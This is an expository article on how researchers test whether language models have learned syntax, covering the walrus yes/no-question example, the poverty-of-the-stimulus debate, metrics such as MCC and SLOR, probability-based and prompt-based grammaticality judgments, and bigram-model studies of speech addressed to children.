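# Grammaticality Judgments and Sentence Transformations as Tests of Syntax in Language Models

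## Grammar rules and two ways to test whether a model has learned them

Syntax is the set of rules by which the words of a language combine into phrases and sentences. A language model is a program that learns to predict words from a large body of text. Its makers don't give it these rules, yet the text it produces mostly obeys them. Researchers have two main ways to test whether a model has learned syntax or something that merely resembles it. In a judgment test, the model classifies a sentence as acceptable or unacceptable, or picks the best of several sentences. In a transformation test, it changes a sentence into a grammatically related one, for example a statement into a question. Both tests come from the study of people. Linguists have long relied on speakers' judgments, and Crain and Nakayama (1987) prompted thirty children aged three to five to ask yes/no questions.

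English yes/no questions remain the classic case. To turn "My walrus can giggle" into "Can my walrus giggle?", a speaker moves the auxiliary verb (a helping verb such as *can*, *will* or *is*) to the front. McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2018), in *Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus*, use this example to set out two rules that would each produce the question. The hierarchical rule moves the auxiliary of the main clause. The linear rule moves the first auxiliary in the word string, whichever clause it belongs to. Both rules give the same result here because the sentence has only one auxiliary.

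The rules give different results for "My walrus that will eat can giggle" because the subject contains a relative clause, *that will eat*, whose auxiliary comes before the main auxiliary, *can*. The table shows the output of each rule, and an asterisk marks an ungrammatical sentence.

| Statement | Hierarchical rule | Linear rule |
|---|---|---|
| My walrus can giggle. | Can my walrus giggle? | Can my walrus giggle? |
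| My walrus can confuse the newt that will eat. | Can my walrus confuse the newt that will eat? | Can my walrus confuse the newt that will eat? |
| My walrus that will eat can giggle. | Can my walrus that will eat giggle? | \*Will my walrus that eat can giggle? |

As the middle row shows, a second auxiliary is not enough to separate the rules. It has to stand before the main one.

### Structure dependence

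The brackets in [my walrus [that will eat]] can giggle show how the words group into phrases. A learner can apply the linear rule by scanning the words from left to right until it finds an auxiliary. To apply the hierarchical rule, the learner must have grouped *that will eat* with *my walrus*, so that *will* lies inside the subject and *can* is the only auxiliary left in the main clause. Linguists call a rule structure-dependent if it applies to words according to their grouping into phrases.

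The linguist Noam Chomsky contrasted such rules with operations that ignore phrases, such as swapping the first and last words of a sentence, arranging its words by length, or moving the leftmost *will* to the front. *The Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus* (Lasnik and Lidz, 2016) reprints the passage. Chomsky claimed that no human language uses such operations, although they are not more complicated in any absolute sense. The philosopher Hilary Putnam objected that no sane person would propose the linear rule. Chomsky agreed, and answered that this was what needed explaining.

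A structure-dependent rule also ties each question to a particular statement. *Poverty of the Stimulus Revisited* (Berwick, Pietroski and colleagues, 2011) gives the example "Can eagles that fly eat?" An English speaker can use it to ask whether eagles that fly are able to eat, but not whether eagles that are able to fly eat, even though the second question also makes sense. Similarly, "Will my walrus that can eat giggle?" is grammatical, but it is the question form of "My walrus that can eat will giggle", so it is the wrong answer for the original walrus statement.

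Chomsky used the two rules to argue that part of grammar is inborn, in what is known as the poverty of the stimulus argument. To reject the linear rule, a child would need to hear questions like "Can my walrus that will eat giggle?", and Chomsky held that a person might go through life without hearing one. He predicted that children would still form such a question correctly at the first attempt. He reasoned that if experience leaves the choice open and all children choose alike, the preference must come from the child. Geoffrey Pullum and Barbara Scholz found such questions in every corpus they searched and estimated that they made up at least 1% of questions. Lasnik and Lidz reply that those corpora were newspapers, and cite a count by Julie Legate and Charles Yang of speech addressed to children, in which the relevant cases made up less than 0.07% of utterances. The gap is smaller than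 it looks, because the first figure is a share of questions and the second a share of all utterances. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.22% for its own corpus, which mixes transcribed speech with simple written texts. Children do hear some of these questions, though rarely, and linguists still dispute what this implies about inborn grammar.

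Frequency is not the only difficulty, because a learner could adopt many rules besides these two. For example, it could front the *last* auxiliary in the string. This rule gives the correct question for "My walrus that will eat can giggle" and fails only on sentences like "My walrus can confuse the newt that will eat", where it produces "\*Will my walrus can confuse the newt that eat?" Lasnik and Lidz make the general point that eliminating one rival does not establish the hierarchical rule, since any finite set of sentences fits indefinitely many grammars. A researcher testing a model faces the same problem as the child, because the set of test items is also finite.

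### Competence, grammaticality and acceptability

Chomsky, in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), separated competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the use of that language in concrete situations. People abandon sentences halfway, get distracted and run out of memory, but this does not show that they do not know the rules. They also do not need to be aware of the rules or able to state them. Syntactic competence in this sense is knowledge of the structural rules of a language, rather than success on any one task that uses them. A test score is a measure of performance, for a model as for a person, and researchers infer competence from it.

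A sentence is grammatical if it conforms to the rules of the language. Its acceptability is how natural it seems to speakers, which depends on grammar but also on length, meaning and frequency. A sentence can be grammatical but unacceptable, or the reverse.

"Vehicles that engineers who car companies trust build crash every day", an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Linguistics*, is grammatical on the usual analysis, yet hardly anyone can follow it. It means that car companies trust the engineers, the engineers build the vehicles, and the vehicles crash. Chomsky attributed the difficulty of sentences with this structure to memory, because the reader has to keep two unfinished clauses in mind while reading a third. *Acceptable Ungrammatical Sentences, Unacceptable Grammatical Sentences* (Leivada and Westergaard, 2020) discusses an ungrammatical sentence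 that speakers tend to accept, "More people have been to Russia than I have". *More people* requires a comparison between two numbers of people, but *than I have* supplies one person and no number. Many people who accept the sentence can even give it a meaning, such as that people have been to Russia more times than the speaker has, but the words don't express that.

Some linguists think Chomsky's distinction gives too little weight to how people actually use language. Fred Karlsson searched written and spoken material extensively and found that clauses nested as deeply as those in the vehicle sentence are extremely rare. He saw no reason to count anything deeper as grammatical, and for speech he set the limit one level lower. On that view the vehicle sentence is ungrammatical when spoken, and memory limits aren't needed to explain why it fails. Nobody can observe grammaticality directly,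 and as Leivada and Westergaard stress, researchers infer it mainly from speakers' sense of what is acceptable. Test designers therefore do best with sentences that are either both grammatical and acceptable or neither. The walrus questions are reasonably safe because the correct one, though a little silly, is short enough to follow, and everyone would reject the starred one.

### The two tests on the walrus sentence

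A judgment test can present "Can my walrus that will eat giggle?" alongside "\*Will my walrus that eat can giggle?" and record which one the model prefers. The two sentences form a minimal pair, meaning that they differ in one small respect (here, which auxiliary is fronted) and only one is grammatical.

Researchers can test whether a model has learned a grammar rule by asking it directly whether a sentence is grammatical. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, object that the answer depends on more than grammar, because a model that had never encountered the word "grammatical" could not answer correctly however much syntax it had learned. Researchers can instead compare the probabilities the model assigns to sentences, but probability also depends on more than grammar. Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" was very improbable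 when he coined it, yet English speakers recognize it as well formed.

The minimal pair is meant to avoid this problem. Hu and colleagues treat the probability of a sentence as depending jointly on how likely anyone is to want to express its message and whether the speaker has expressed it grammatically. If a researcher compares "Cordelia went to the store herself" with "\*He went to the store herself", a model may well favor the ungrammatical sentence because people write about "he" far more often than about a Cordelia, so the result is little evidence about the model's grammar. The comparison is informative only if both sentences express the same message, or nearly the same. The walrus pair meets this condition because both versions attempt the same question. They also contain the same seven words, so neither length nor the frequency of single words can favor one version. The frequency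 of neighboring pairs of words still can, which is why researchers have also tried the test on a bigram model, which scores a sentence from such pairs alone.

Judgment tests often use sentence pairs in which a nearby word suggests the wrong answer. *Schrödinger's tree* (Kulmizev and Nivre, 2022) describes the standard example, "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" paired with the ungrammatical "\*The keys to the cabinet is on the table". The verb has to agree with *keys*, the head of the subject phrase, but agreement with the nearest noun, *cabinet*, would produce *is*. When a model gives *are* a higher probability than *is* after *the keys to the cabinet*, researchers count this as a sign that it has used the structure of the phrase.

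In a transformation test, the model gets only the statement "My walrus that will eat can giggle" and an instruction to turn it into a question. It must write the question itself rather than choose between alternatives. The first word is enough to distinguish the two rules, since *can* fits the hierarchical rule and *will* fits the linear one. The model may still drop or repeat a later word, and whether that should count against its syntax depends on what the researcher wanted to measure.

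The two tests also differ in what they count as correct. "Will my walrus that can eat giggle?" is grammatical, so a model judging single sentences should accept it, but it is the wrong answer when the model is asked to turn the walrus statement into a question, because it corresponds to a different statement. Lasnik and Lidz insist that the original argument was about this relation between questions and statements, not the grammaticality of individual questions. On their reading, the transformation test comes closer to the hierarchical rule as Chomsky meant it, although a judgment test can also come close if it shows the model the statement along with the candidate questions.

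Either test can be combined with a withheld-case design. The researcher trains a model only on examples that fit both rules, such as questions formed from "My walrus can giggle", and then tests it on statements where the rules disagree, such as "My walrus that will eat can giggle". McCoy and colleagues' version for neural networks also included statements of the withheld type in the training set for the network to copy unchanged, since it might otherwise have learned that subjects never contain relative clauses.

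### What a high score allows one to infer

A high score on a judgment test shows that the model separates the good sentences from the bad ones among the items the researcher chose. The score is evidence of syntactic competence to the extent that no simpler method would have separated them equally well. Researchers call such a method a shortcut, meaning a rule that gives the right answer on the test items without the structural knowledge the test is meant to measure. If every item resembled the walrus sentence, a model could score perfectly with the shortcut of fronting the last auxiliary. Adding items like the newt sentence would expose that shortcut.

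A high score on a transformation test rules out more, since the model must put every word in place, but the last-auxiliary rule would produce perfect walrus questions too. How to interpret a score therefore depends largely on what the model saw in training. Most judgment tests, as Kulmizev and Nivre note, examine models already trained on large amounts of ordinary text, which may well include the questions that distinguish the rules. Other studies train a model from scratch and control all of its examples, which are usually sentences generated from a small artificial grammar. Researchers then know what evidence the model has seen and can attribute a correct answer on a question type withheld from training to how the model generalized, but the language is much smaller than English.

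## Three ways to get a grammaticality judgment from a model

A language model outputs probabilities for words, so researchers need a method for getting grammaticality judgments from it. They can train a classifier on sentences that linguists have labelled, compare the probabilities the model assigns to two versions of a sentence, or ask the model in a prompt whether a sentence is grammatical. The same model can score near chance by one method and almost perfectly by another.

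### Training a classifier on labelled sentences

Warstadt, Singh and Bowman (2018), in *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments*, built the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability (CoLA) for this purpose. It contains 10,657 English sentences from 23 linguistics publications, mostly textbooks and research articles, each labeled with its original author's judgment. For instance, "Betsy buttered the toast" is acceptable and "\*Betsy buttered at the toast" is not. The corpus excludes sentences that are odd only because of how the world works, such as "Bill fell off the ladder in an hour", and sentences that break only schoolbook rules, such as the one against ending with a preposition.

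They trained their best classifier in two stages. They first trained a recurrent neural network, which reads a sentence word by word, to tell real sentences from fakes. The fakes were real sentences with some words shuffled, or strings sampled from a language model, so this stage needed no grammaticality labels. The network learned to turn any sentence into a list of numbers. They then froze the network and trained a small classifier on 8,551 CoLA sentences to turn that list into a probability that the sentence was acceptable. They kept the remaining sentences for tuning and testing, and about half of those came from publications not used in training.

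Of the CoLA sentences, 70.5% are acceptable, so a classifier that always answers "acceptable" has an accuracy of 70.5% without looking at a single word. Warstadt and colleagues therefore also report the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how closely the classifier's answers track the labels:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and TN are the numbers of acceptable and unacceptable sentences that the classifier gets right. FP is the number of unacceptable sentences it accepts, and FN is the number of acceptable ones it rejects. A perfect classifier scores 1, and one whose answers are unrelated to the labels scores 0 on average. If a classifier accepts every sentence, TN and FN are both zero, so the numerator and denominator are too, and the score is set to 0 by convention.

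The table works this out for three invented classifiers on 100 sentences, 70 of them acceptable.

| Classifier | Accepts, of 70 acceptable | Accepts, of 30 unacceptable | Accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "acceptable" | 70 | 30 | 70% | 0 |
| Leans towards "acceptable" | 63 | 21 | 72% | 0.25 |
| Leans less | 54 | 12 | 72% | 0.36 |

Real classifiers show the same effect. Two that Warstadt and colleagues trained had accuracies of 76.6% and 70.6% but nearly the same MCC, 0.302 and 0.300. Their best classifier reached 77.2% accuracy and an MCC of 0.341, which fell to 73.2% and 0.281 on sentences from unfamiliar publications. Five doctoral students in linguistics, judging 200 of the sentences, agreed with the labels 86.1% of the time on average, with an MCC of 0.697. The best classifier seems fairly close to the students in accuracy, but its MCC is only about half of theirs.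 It did badly on sentences with questions and relative clauses, both of which appear in the walrus sentence.

A trained classifier judges one sentence at a time, as a linguist does. But Ide, Nishida and colleagues (2024), in *How to Make the Most of LLMs' Grammatical Knowledge for Acceptability Judgments*, object that its score mixes what the model already knew with what the classifier learned from the labels. Warstadt and colleagues have some evidence that the labels contribute little, since a classifier needed as few as 300 of them to learn much of what it did. The drop on unfamiliar publications is evidence against this, because it suggests that the classifiers had partly specialized in the constructions they trained on.

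### Comparing the probabilities of two sentences

A probability comparison needs no labels for training. A language model that reads from left to right assigns each word a probability given the words before it, and the log probability of a sentence s with n words is the sum

log P(s) = log P(w₁) + log P(w₂ | w₁) + … + log P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Researchers sum the log probabilities of the words in each sentence of a minimal pair and count the model as correct if the grammatical sentence has the higher total. Accuracy is the share of pairs the model gets right, and chance is 50%. For example, "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" can be paired with the same sentence using *is*. The first five words are identical, so they add the same amount to both sums. If the model gives *are* a probability of 0.06 and *is* 0.02, and gives the remaining words the same probabilities in both sentences, the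 grammatical sentence scores higher by log 3, or about 1.1. The usual sources of pairs are BLiMP, a benchmark of 67,000 computer-generated English pairs, and Zorro, which uses a child's vocabulary. Simple position rules solve some of the items in both.

Masked models, such as BERT, learn to predict a hidden word from the words on both sides. To score a sentence, researchers hide each word in turn, record the log probability of the original word given all the others, and add up the results. The total is not the log probability of the sentence. In *Burkina Faso*, for example, each word is almost certain given the other, so the rare name barely lowers the total. This rarely matters within a minimal pair, because the name occurs in both sentences.

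Length and word frequency are a bigger problem when the sentences differ more. Each additional word multiplies the probability by a number below one, so long sentences score worse than short ones, and rare words pull the score down whatever the grammar. The simplest remedy is to divide log P(s) by the number of words. PenLP, a gentler one, divides it by ((5 + n)/6)^0.8. The syntactic log-odds ratio, or SLOR, corrects for frequency as well:

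SLOR(s) = (log P(s) − log Pᵤ(s)) / n

Here Pᵤ(s) is the product of the frequencies of the individual words. Suppose a model gives "The cat slept" a probability of 10⁻⁷ and "The lynx slept" 10⁻¹⁰. If *lynx* is a thousand times rarer than *cat*, Pᵤ also falls by a factor of a thousand, say from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹². In base-10 logarithms, SLOR is (−7 + 9)/3 for the first sentence and (−10 + 12)/3 for the second, or about 0.67 for both. SLOR thus measures how much more likely words are, on average, in their context than on their own.

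These corrections help less with well-made pairs, because the two sentences already have nearly the same words. Ide and colleagues found that on BLiMP, Llama 3 70B chose correctly in 79.6% of pairs by plain log probability, 79.2% by PenLP and 77.1% by average log probability per word.

### The dispute over gradient acceptability

Lau, Clark and Lappin (2016) made SLOR prominent with *Grammaticality, Acceptability, and Probability*, which argued that speakers' judgments come in degrees and that probabilistic models can predict them. To get sentences of varying quality, they machine-translated 500 English sentences into four other languages and back, then collected ratings from crowd workers. They also ran tests on Wikipedia text in four languages. For those tests, Lappin and Lau's *Gradient Probabilistic Models vs Categorical Grammars* reports that the ratings correlated with a recurrent network's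 SLOR scores at 0.57 for English, 0.60 for Spanish, 0.61 for Russian and 0.69 for German.

Sprouse, Yankama and colleagues (2018), in *Colorless green ideas do sleep furiously*, replied that garbled translations are a poor test of syntax. They tested two of the models on 150 contrasts from a linguistics journal, 105 sets of examples from a textbook, and all 120 orderings of the five words in Chomsky's sentence. They estimated that the models explained 13% to 31% of the variation in ratings that a yes/no grammar leaves unexplained. But they also found a loss of 43% to 49% in how well the models accounted for the overall split between good and bad sentences, and the models got 12% to 35% of the controlled contrasts wrong.

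Lappin and Lau answered that the "yes/no grammar" in this comparison was only the linguists' judgments, compared with the crowd's ratings. Nobody had built a yes/no grammar that could classify arbitrary sentences, so the models had no real competitor. Lappin and Lau are right about that, but it does not establish their larger claim. A correlation of 0.6 with ratings shows that probability predicts acceptability, which depends on more than grammar. Sprouse and colleagues can therefore accept that ratings come in degrees and still maintain that the underlying grammar is yes/no.

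SLOR is not the best score for every kind of model. According to *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026), PenLP predicted human ratings best for the first generation of transformers (the design that today's language models also use).

### Asking the model in a prompt

Prompting requires access only to the model's answers, which are all that outsiders can get from many commercial models. The researcher asks something like "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?", adds the sentence, and counts the correct replies. The count depends on how well the model distinguishes grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones and on how readily it answers "yes".

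Suppose a model answers "yes" to 95 of 100 grammatical sentences and to 84 of 100 ungrammatical ones. It is right 95 + 16 = 111 times out of 200, an accuracy of 56%. With 140 grammatical and 60 ungrammatical sentences, the same model would be right roughly 143 times, or 71%, and with only grammatical sentences it would score 95%. The scores differ only because the mix of sentences does.

These figures are close to those for a real model. Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, tested two versions of GPT-3, davinci2 and davinci3, and an early ChatGPT. They used 80 sentences, half of them grammatical, with ten for each of eight phenomena, such as agreement with a distracting noun and clauses nested inside clauses. They asked each model about each sentence ten times, for 800 answers per model. The last two columns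 of the table are calculated from the two before them.

| Model | Share of "yes" answers | Accuracy | "Yes" to grammatical | "Yes" to ungrammatical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci2 | 60.0% | 59.0% | 69% | 51% |
| davinci3 | 89.1% | 55.6% | 95% | 84% |
| ChatGPT | 75.0% | 57.0% | 82% | 68% |

The bias towards "yes" does not fully explain the poor results. Dentella and colleagues also calculated d′, which measures the ability to distinguish two kinds of item separately from the tendency to give one answer. The average was 0.63, where 0 is chance. An unbiased model with that d′ would be about 62% accurate, which is still poor.

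The answers were also unstable. About one time in five, a model's answer differed from its previous answer to the same sentence, and repetition did not help. Some of this instability comes from the default settings Dentella and colleagues used, under which a model picks its words partly at random. If it draws "yes" with a probability of 0.9, two successive answers will differ 18% of the time with no change in the model. Eighty English speakers who judged the same sentences did about as well as the models on the grammatical ones and far better on the ungrammatical ones, and their answers grew steadier with repetition. Dentella and colleagues concluded that there was no good reason yet to adopt such models as theories of human language.

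Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, used probabilities to test models on the same materials. For each of the 80 sentences, they wrote a counterpart that differed only in the grammatical feature being tested, then checked which sentence in the pair the two GPT-3 models assigned a higher probability. The models scored at or near 100% on every phenomenon except nested clauses, on which human participants scored below chance, at 47.1%. The probability differences also correlated with human answers to individual sentences, at about 0.7 in absolute value.

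Hu, Mahowald and colleagues also questioned the labels, because 43% of the participants accepted sentences like "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which Dentella and colleagues had marked as ungrammatical. Their other objection was that the participants had pressed one of two keys, while the models had answered freely. When they gave the models the exact human instructions, with "C" for correct and "N" for not correct, the bias towards "yes" disappeared in every model except davinci2. Both GPT-3 models still performed near chance. The newer GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 did better than the participants had, although the sentences were online by then and could have been in the models' training data.

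Davinci3 was near chance when asked and near perfect when scored by probability, but the second test also used pairs of sentences instead of single ones. Ide and colleagues asked about each sentence of a pair separately, but ignored the answer and compared the probability of "Yes" relative to "No". A general lean towards "Yes" raises both values and cancels out. With this method, the version of Llama 3 trained to follow instructions got 88.9% of BLiMP pairs right, against 77.1% by plain log probability and 88.6% for people. The version without that training did worse with this method (73.6%) than by log probability (79.6%). Prompts therefore underestimate some models, but give higher scores than log probability once a model has learned to answer questions.

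None of these methods worked well on pairs in which the bad sentence reorders the words of the good one, as in the walrus pair.

Later tests of prompted judgments have given uneven results. In *Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models* (2025), GPT-4 rated English and Norwegian sentences, usually giving grammatical ones 4 or 5 and ungrammatical ones 1 or 2. It made no mistakes on word order in English inversion. It was right 83% of the time on English sentences in which one question word belongs to two joined clauses, as in "What did Mary buy and John sell?", but only 29% of the time on their Norwegian equivalents. According to *Explain-then-Process* (2025), some errors arise because models often begin by paraphrasing or translating the sentence, and so lose the feature that makes it ungrammatical. In *Language in vivo vs. in silico*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2024) tested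 larger models and concluded that size helps but does not make them as accurate as people. A prompted judgment depends on the model's grammar and on its ability to understand the question, keep the sentence intact and report an answer, so a low score does not show which of these failed.

### When a probability difference reflects grammar

Hu, Wilcox and colleagues turn their view that probability depends on both message and grammar into a formula. A writer has a message m and either expresses it according to the rules (G = 1) or makes an error (G = 0). The probability of a sentence is the total over all the routes that lead to it:

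P(s) = Σ P(s | m, G) × P(G | m) × P(m), summed over all messages and both values of G

Nearly all the probability of a grammatical sentence comes from the one message that it correctly expresses, so P(s) ≈ P(m). Its ungrammatical partner s′, one error away, can arise only by mistake. Its probability is therefore roughly P(s′) ≈ ε × A × P(m), where ε is the small chance of an error and A is a factor that Hu, Wilcox and colleagues treat as constant. Taking logarithms and subtracting removes the message:

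log P(s) − log P(s′) ≈ −log(ε × A)

The remainder depends only on the error. In a mismatched pair like the one about Cordelia, the message terms do not cancel and can outweigh the effect of the error.

Hu, Wilcox and colleagues illustrate this with the moon. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, gives "\*The moon emerge" a higher probability than the grammatical "The moons emerge", because people seldom write about several moons. With invented numbers, if the message about one moon has a probability of 10⁻⁶, the message about several moons 10⁻⁹, and an agreement error happens one time in a hundred, then the ungrammatical sentence has a probability of 10⁻⁸ and the grammatical one 10⁻⁹. The fair comparison for "\*The moon emerge" is "The moon emerges", which has a probability of about 10⁻⁶, a hundred times that of the ungrammatical sentence.

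They tested the account on 280,000 English and Chinese sentence pairs. If the probabilities of both sentences in a pair depend on the probability of the same message, the bad sentence should tend to be more probable when the good one is. This held for every model they tried, though the correlation was weaker when the two sentences differed more in meaning. The difference in log probability between the two sentences also correlated with the difference in their human ratings. In English, this correlation was again weaker for pairs that differed more in meaning, but the pattern was not clear in the Chinese data.

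The account assumes that errors are rare and about equally likely whatever the message. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues acknowledge that people may make more errors when a message requires several nested clauses, and nested clauses were the one phenomenon on which the GPT-3 models had failed. If people got a construction wrong more often than right, a model that matched their usage perfectly would give the mistake a higher probability than the correct form.

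### Judging one sentence at a time

People can reject "\*Apple ate I an" without seeing a second sentence. Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024) objected in *Reply to Hu et al* that scoring people on single sentences and models on pairs applies two standards and overestimates the models. They argued that if probability reveals grammar, some cutoff should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The best cutoff they found in the GPT-3 probabilities classified 60% of the sentences correctly for davinci2 and 58% for davinci3. That is hardly better than the models' answers to prompts, which suggests that most of the improvement had come from the pairing.

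Hu, Wilcox and colleagues accept the finding but not the conclusion. Sentences can be of any length, and longer ones tend toward ever lower probability, so for any ungrammatical sentence there are infinitely many less probable grammatical ones. They expect a cutoff to fail because unpaired sentences express different messages, and so differ in probability for reasons other than grammar. They measured how well scores separate the two groups with the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen grammatical sentence outscores a randomly chosen ungrammatical one. The AUC never exceeded 0.75, even with SLOR or a per-word average, while accuracy on matched pairs was about 80%. They think researchers should fit a test to whatever they are testing.

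People, too, seem to find pairs easier. Warstadt and colleagues found that the majority judgment of their five students differed from 13% of the CoLA labels, a higher rate of disagreement than other researchers had found with pairs. But the objection remains, because current theories of grammar mostly predict whether a single sentence is grammatical, and a preference between two sentences does not test that prediction directly.

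Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, tested eight models of up to 32 billion parameters. They changed the endings of 50 ordinary sentences, such as "John was craving a glass of cold water". "Water cold" breaks a rule of grammar, "cold tears" is strange but possible, and "cold laptops" makes no sense. If a drop in probability were a sign of ungrammaticality, "water cold" should have caused the largest drop. In all eight models the nonsensical endings caused a larger drop than the ungrammatical ones, and in seven the ungrammatical endings did not differ significantly from the strange ones.

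The result shows that a drop in probability does not always mean a sentence is ungrammatical. It does not count against comparing matched pairs. A message about someone craving laptops is much less probable than one about someone craving water, so Hu, Wilcox and colleagues would expect a large drop there. But the result does show how much the method depends on the researcher, who has to know beforehand which sentence is ungrammatical and make sure that the two sentences differ in no other way.

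A model might still contain a distinction between good and bad sentences that its probabilities obscure. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, looked for this distinction in the hidden states, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text. They took 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books, damaged a copy of each by inserting, deleting or shuffling words, and trained a linear classifier to tell the hidden states of the originals from those of the copies. Although it was not trained on linguists' examples, the classifier separated the good ones from the bad better than probability did, on both CoLA and BLiMP. It was worse than probability at telling plausible sentences from implausible ones, as expected if it detects grammaticality rather than plausibility. Trained only on English, it reached an AUC of 0.83 on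 Swedish sentences with the model Gemma 2 9B, against 0.66 for probability. On Dutch minimal pairs, however, probability was more accurate in all four models they tried.

As with CoLA, the classifier's success may partly reflect what it has learned for itself. To minimize this, Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, averaged the hidden states of grammatical sentences, subtracted the average for ungrammatical ones, and classified new sentences by which side of the resulting dividing line they fell on. In 25 models, this distinguished grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, even for kinds of error not used in the averages. They also tested the method on pairs like "These dogs like to jump" and "\*These dogs likes to jump". At *dogs*, just before the verb, where neither sentence has an error yet, it did no better than a method fitted to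 randomly shuffled labels.

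## How a bigram model passed a test of question grammar

Well before large language models, researchers compared grammatical with ungrammatical questions in this way to test Chomsky's claim about what children can learn from the speech they hear. Suppose a program with no built-in grammar learns from speech that contains no question like "Is the man who is hungry ordering dinner?", but still scores that question higher than "\*Is the man who hungry is ordering dinner?" The speech must then contain some indirect clue to the right form, and children might not need inborn knowledge to find it.

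Both auxiliaries in these sentences are *is*, so the hierarchical rule and the linear rule give questions with the same first word. The questions differ later because the hierarchical rule moves the main clause's *is* and leaves the relative clause intact (*who is hungry*), while the linear rule moves the relative clause's *is* (*who hungry*) and leaves the main clause's in place.

### A network that predicts the next word

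Lewis and Elman (2001), in *A Connectionist Investigation of Linguistic Arguments from the Poverty of the Stimulus*, trained a simple recurrent network on the problem. At each step, this kind of network predicts the next word and copies its hidden-layer activations into a separate layer. It then uses those activations as input along with the following word, which gives it a memory of what came before. Each word was represented by an arbitrary code, so nothing in the input marked it as a noun or a verb.

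Lewis and Elman generated the training sentences from an artificial grammar, but took the proportions of sentence types from recordings of adults talking to twelve young children. The subject of a yes/no question in those recordings is nearly always a name, a pronoun or a word like *that*, which rarely takes a relative clause. They therefore put relative clauses in statements and in the objects of some questions, as in "Does the little girl like the boy who is smiling?", but never in the subject of a question. They trained the network on three sets of 50,000 sentences, ten times through each, in which relative clauses became gradually more common.

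Lewis and Elman then measured the prediction error at each word of "Is the boy who is smoking crazy?" and "\*Is the boy who smoking is crazy?" The error stayed fairly low throughout the grammatical question. In the ungrammatical one, it was high at *smoking* and at the *is* that followed.

Part of this result requires little grammar. In the artificial language, an auxiliary always followed a relative pronoun, so the network could learn to expect *is* after *the boy who* from relative clauses elsewhere. The prediction at the end of the question is better evidence of grammar. No training sentence had an adjective directly after a participle such as *smoking*, yet the network predicted an adjective after "Is the boy who is smoking", just as it did after "Is the boy". It seems to have treated the long subject like the short one. It also predicted a second auxiliary ("Is the boy who is smoking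 is ..."), a mistake children sometimes make too, though it did so less strongly as training went on. Fitz (2010) notes in *Statistical Learning of Complex Questions* that Lewis and Elman seem to have tested only one question, so it is hard to know how far the result extends.

### Ninety-six pairs out of a hundred

Reali and Christiansen (2005), in *Uncovering the Richness of the Stimulus*, trained a much simpler learner, a bigram model, on 10,705 utterances that nine mothers spoke to their children, aged 13 to 21 months. Typical utterances are "Where is my apple?" and "Oh you need some space". None of them was a yes/no question with a relative clause in its subject.

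A bigram model estimates how likely each word is from the one word before it. The obvious estimate is a proportion: of all the times the first word occurs in the corpus, how often does the second come next? But the proportion is zero for any pair that the corpus happens to lack, and one zero would make the probability of the whole sentence zero. Reali and Christiansen therefore averaged the proportion with the overall frequency of the second word, a technique called smoothing:

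P(w₂ | w₁) = 0.5 × c(w₁ w₂) / c(w₁) + 0.5 × c(w₂) / N

Here c counts occurrences in the corpus and N is the total number of words in it. Reali and Christiansen scored each test sentence by its cross-entropy, the average number of bits of surprise per word:

H(s) = −(1/n) × log₂ [P(w₂ | w₁) × P(w₃ | w₂) × … × P(wₙ | wₙ₋₁)]

The two sentences of a test pair have the same number of words, n, so the one with the lower cross-entropy has the higher probability.

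The test had 100 sentence pairs built on one template. The grammatical member had the form "Is NP who/that is A B?", where NP is a noun phrase and A and B are phrases of various kinds, as in "Is the bunny that is in the school crying?" The ungrammatical member had the form "Is NP who/that A is B?" Every word in the test sentences occurred in the corpus, but none of the sentences did. The model chose the grammatical member of 96 pairs.

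An earlier version of the study, *Reappraising Poverty of Stimulus Argument* (2003), used slightly fewer utterances and reported 95 correct choices for the bigram model and 92 for a trigram model, which uses the two preceding words. Reali and Christiansen concluded that speech to children contains enough indirect evidence to tell the two forms apart. They did not claim that children use this evidence, but suggested that they might, citing experiments by Jenny Saffran and colleagues in which eight-month-old infants learned which syllables tend to follow which.

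### The calculation for one pair

A rule about main clauses and relative clauses has no obvious connection with pairs of neighboring words, so Kam, Stoyneshka and colleagues, linguists at the City University of New York, investigated why the model had succeeded. In *Bigrams and the Richness of the Stimulus* (2008), they first repeated the experiment with 9,643 utterances from the same recordings and 100 sentence pairs of their own. The model chose correctly in 87 of the pairs. They then analyzed the sentences one word pair at a time.

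One of their examples is "Is the little boy who is crying hurt?" with its ungrammatical partner "\*Is the little boy who crying is hurt?" Both begin with the pairs *is the*, *the little*, *little boy* and *boy who*, so these pairs cannot affect the choice. The table gives the smoothed probabilities of the remaining three pairs in each sentence, in thousandths. The first number in each sum comes from the count of the pair, and the second from the overall frequency of its second word.

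| Version | First pair | Second pair | Third pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical | *who is*: 127.66 + 7.18 = 134.84 | *is crying*: 0 + 0.04 = 0.04 | *crying hurt*: 0 + 0.03 = 0.03 |
| Ungrammatical | *who crying*: 0 + 0.04 = 0.04 | *crying is*: 0 + 7.18 = 7.18 | *is hurt*: 0 + 0.03 = 0.03 |

Only one of the six pairs, *who is*, occurs in the corpus. Even *is crying* is missing, because the mothers used *crying* only after *you*, *she's* and *he's*, and the model treats a contraction as a single word. *Who* occurs 47 times and *is* follows it 12 times, so the first term is 0.5 × 12/47, or 0.12766.

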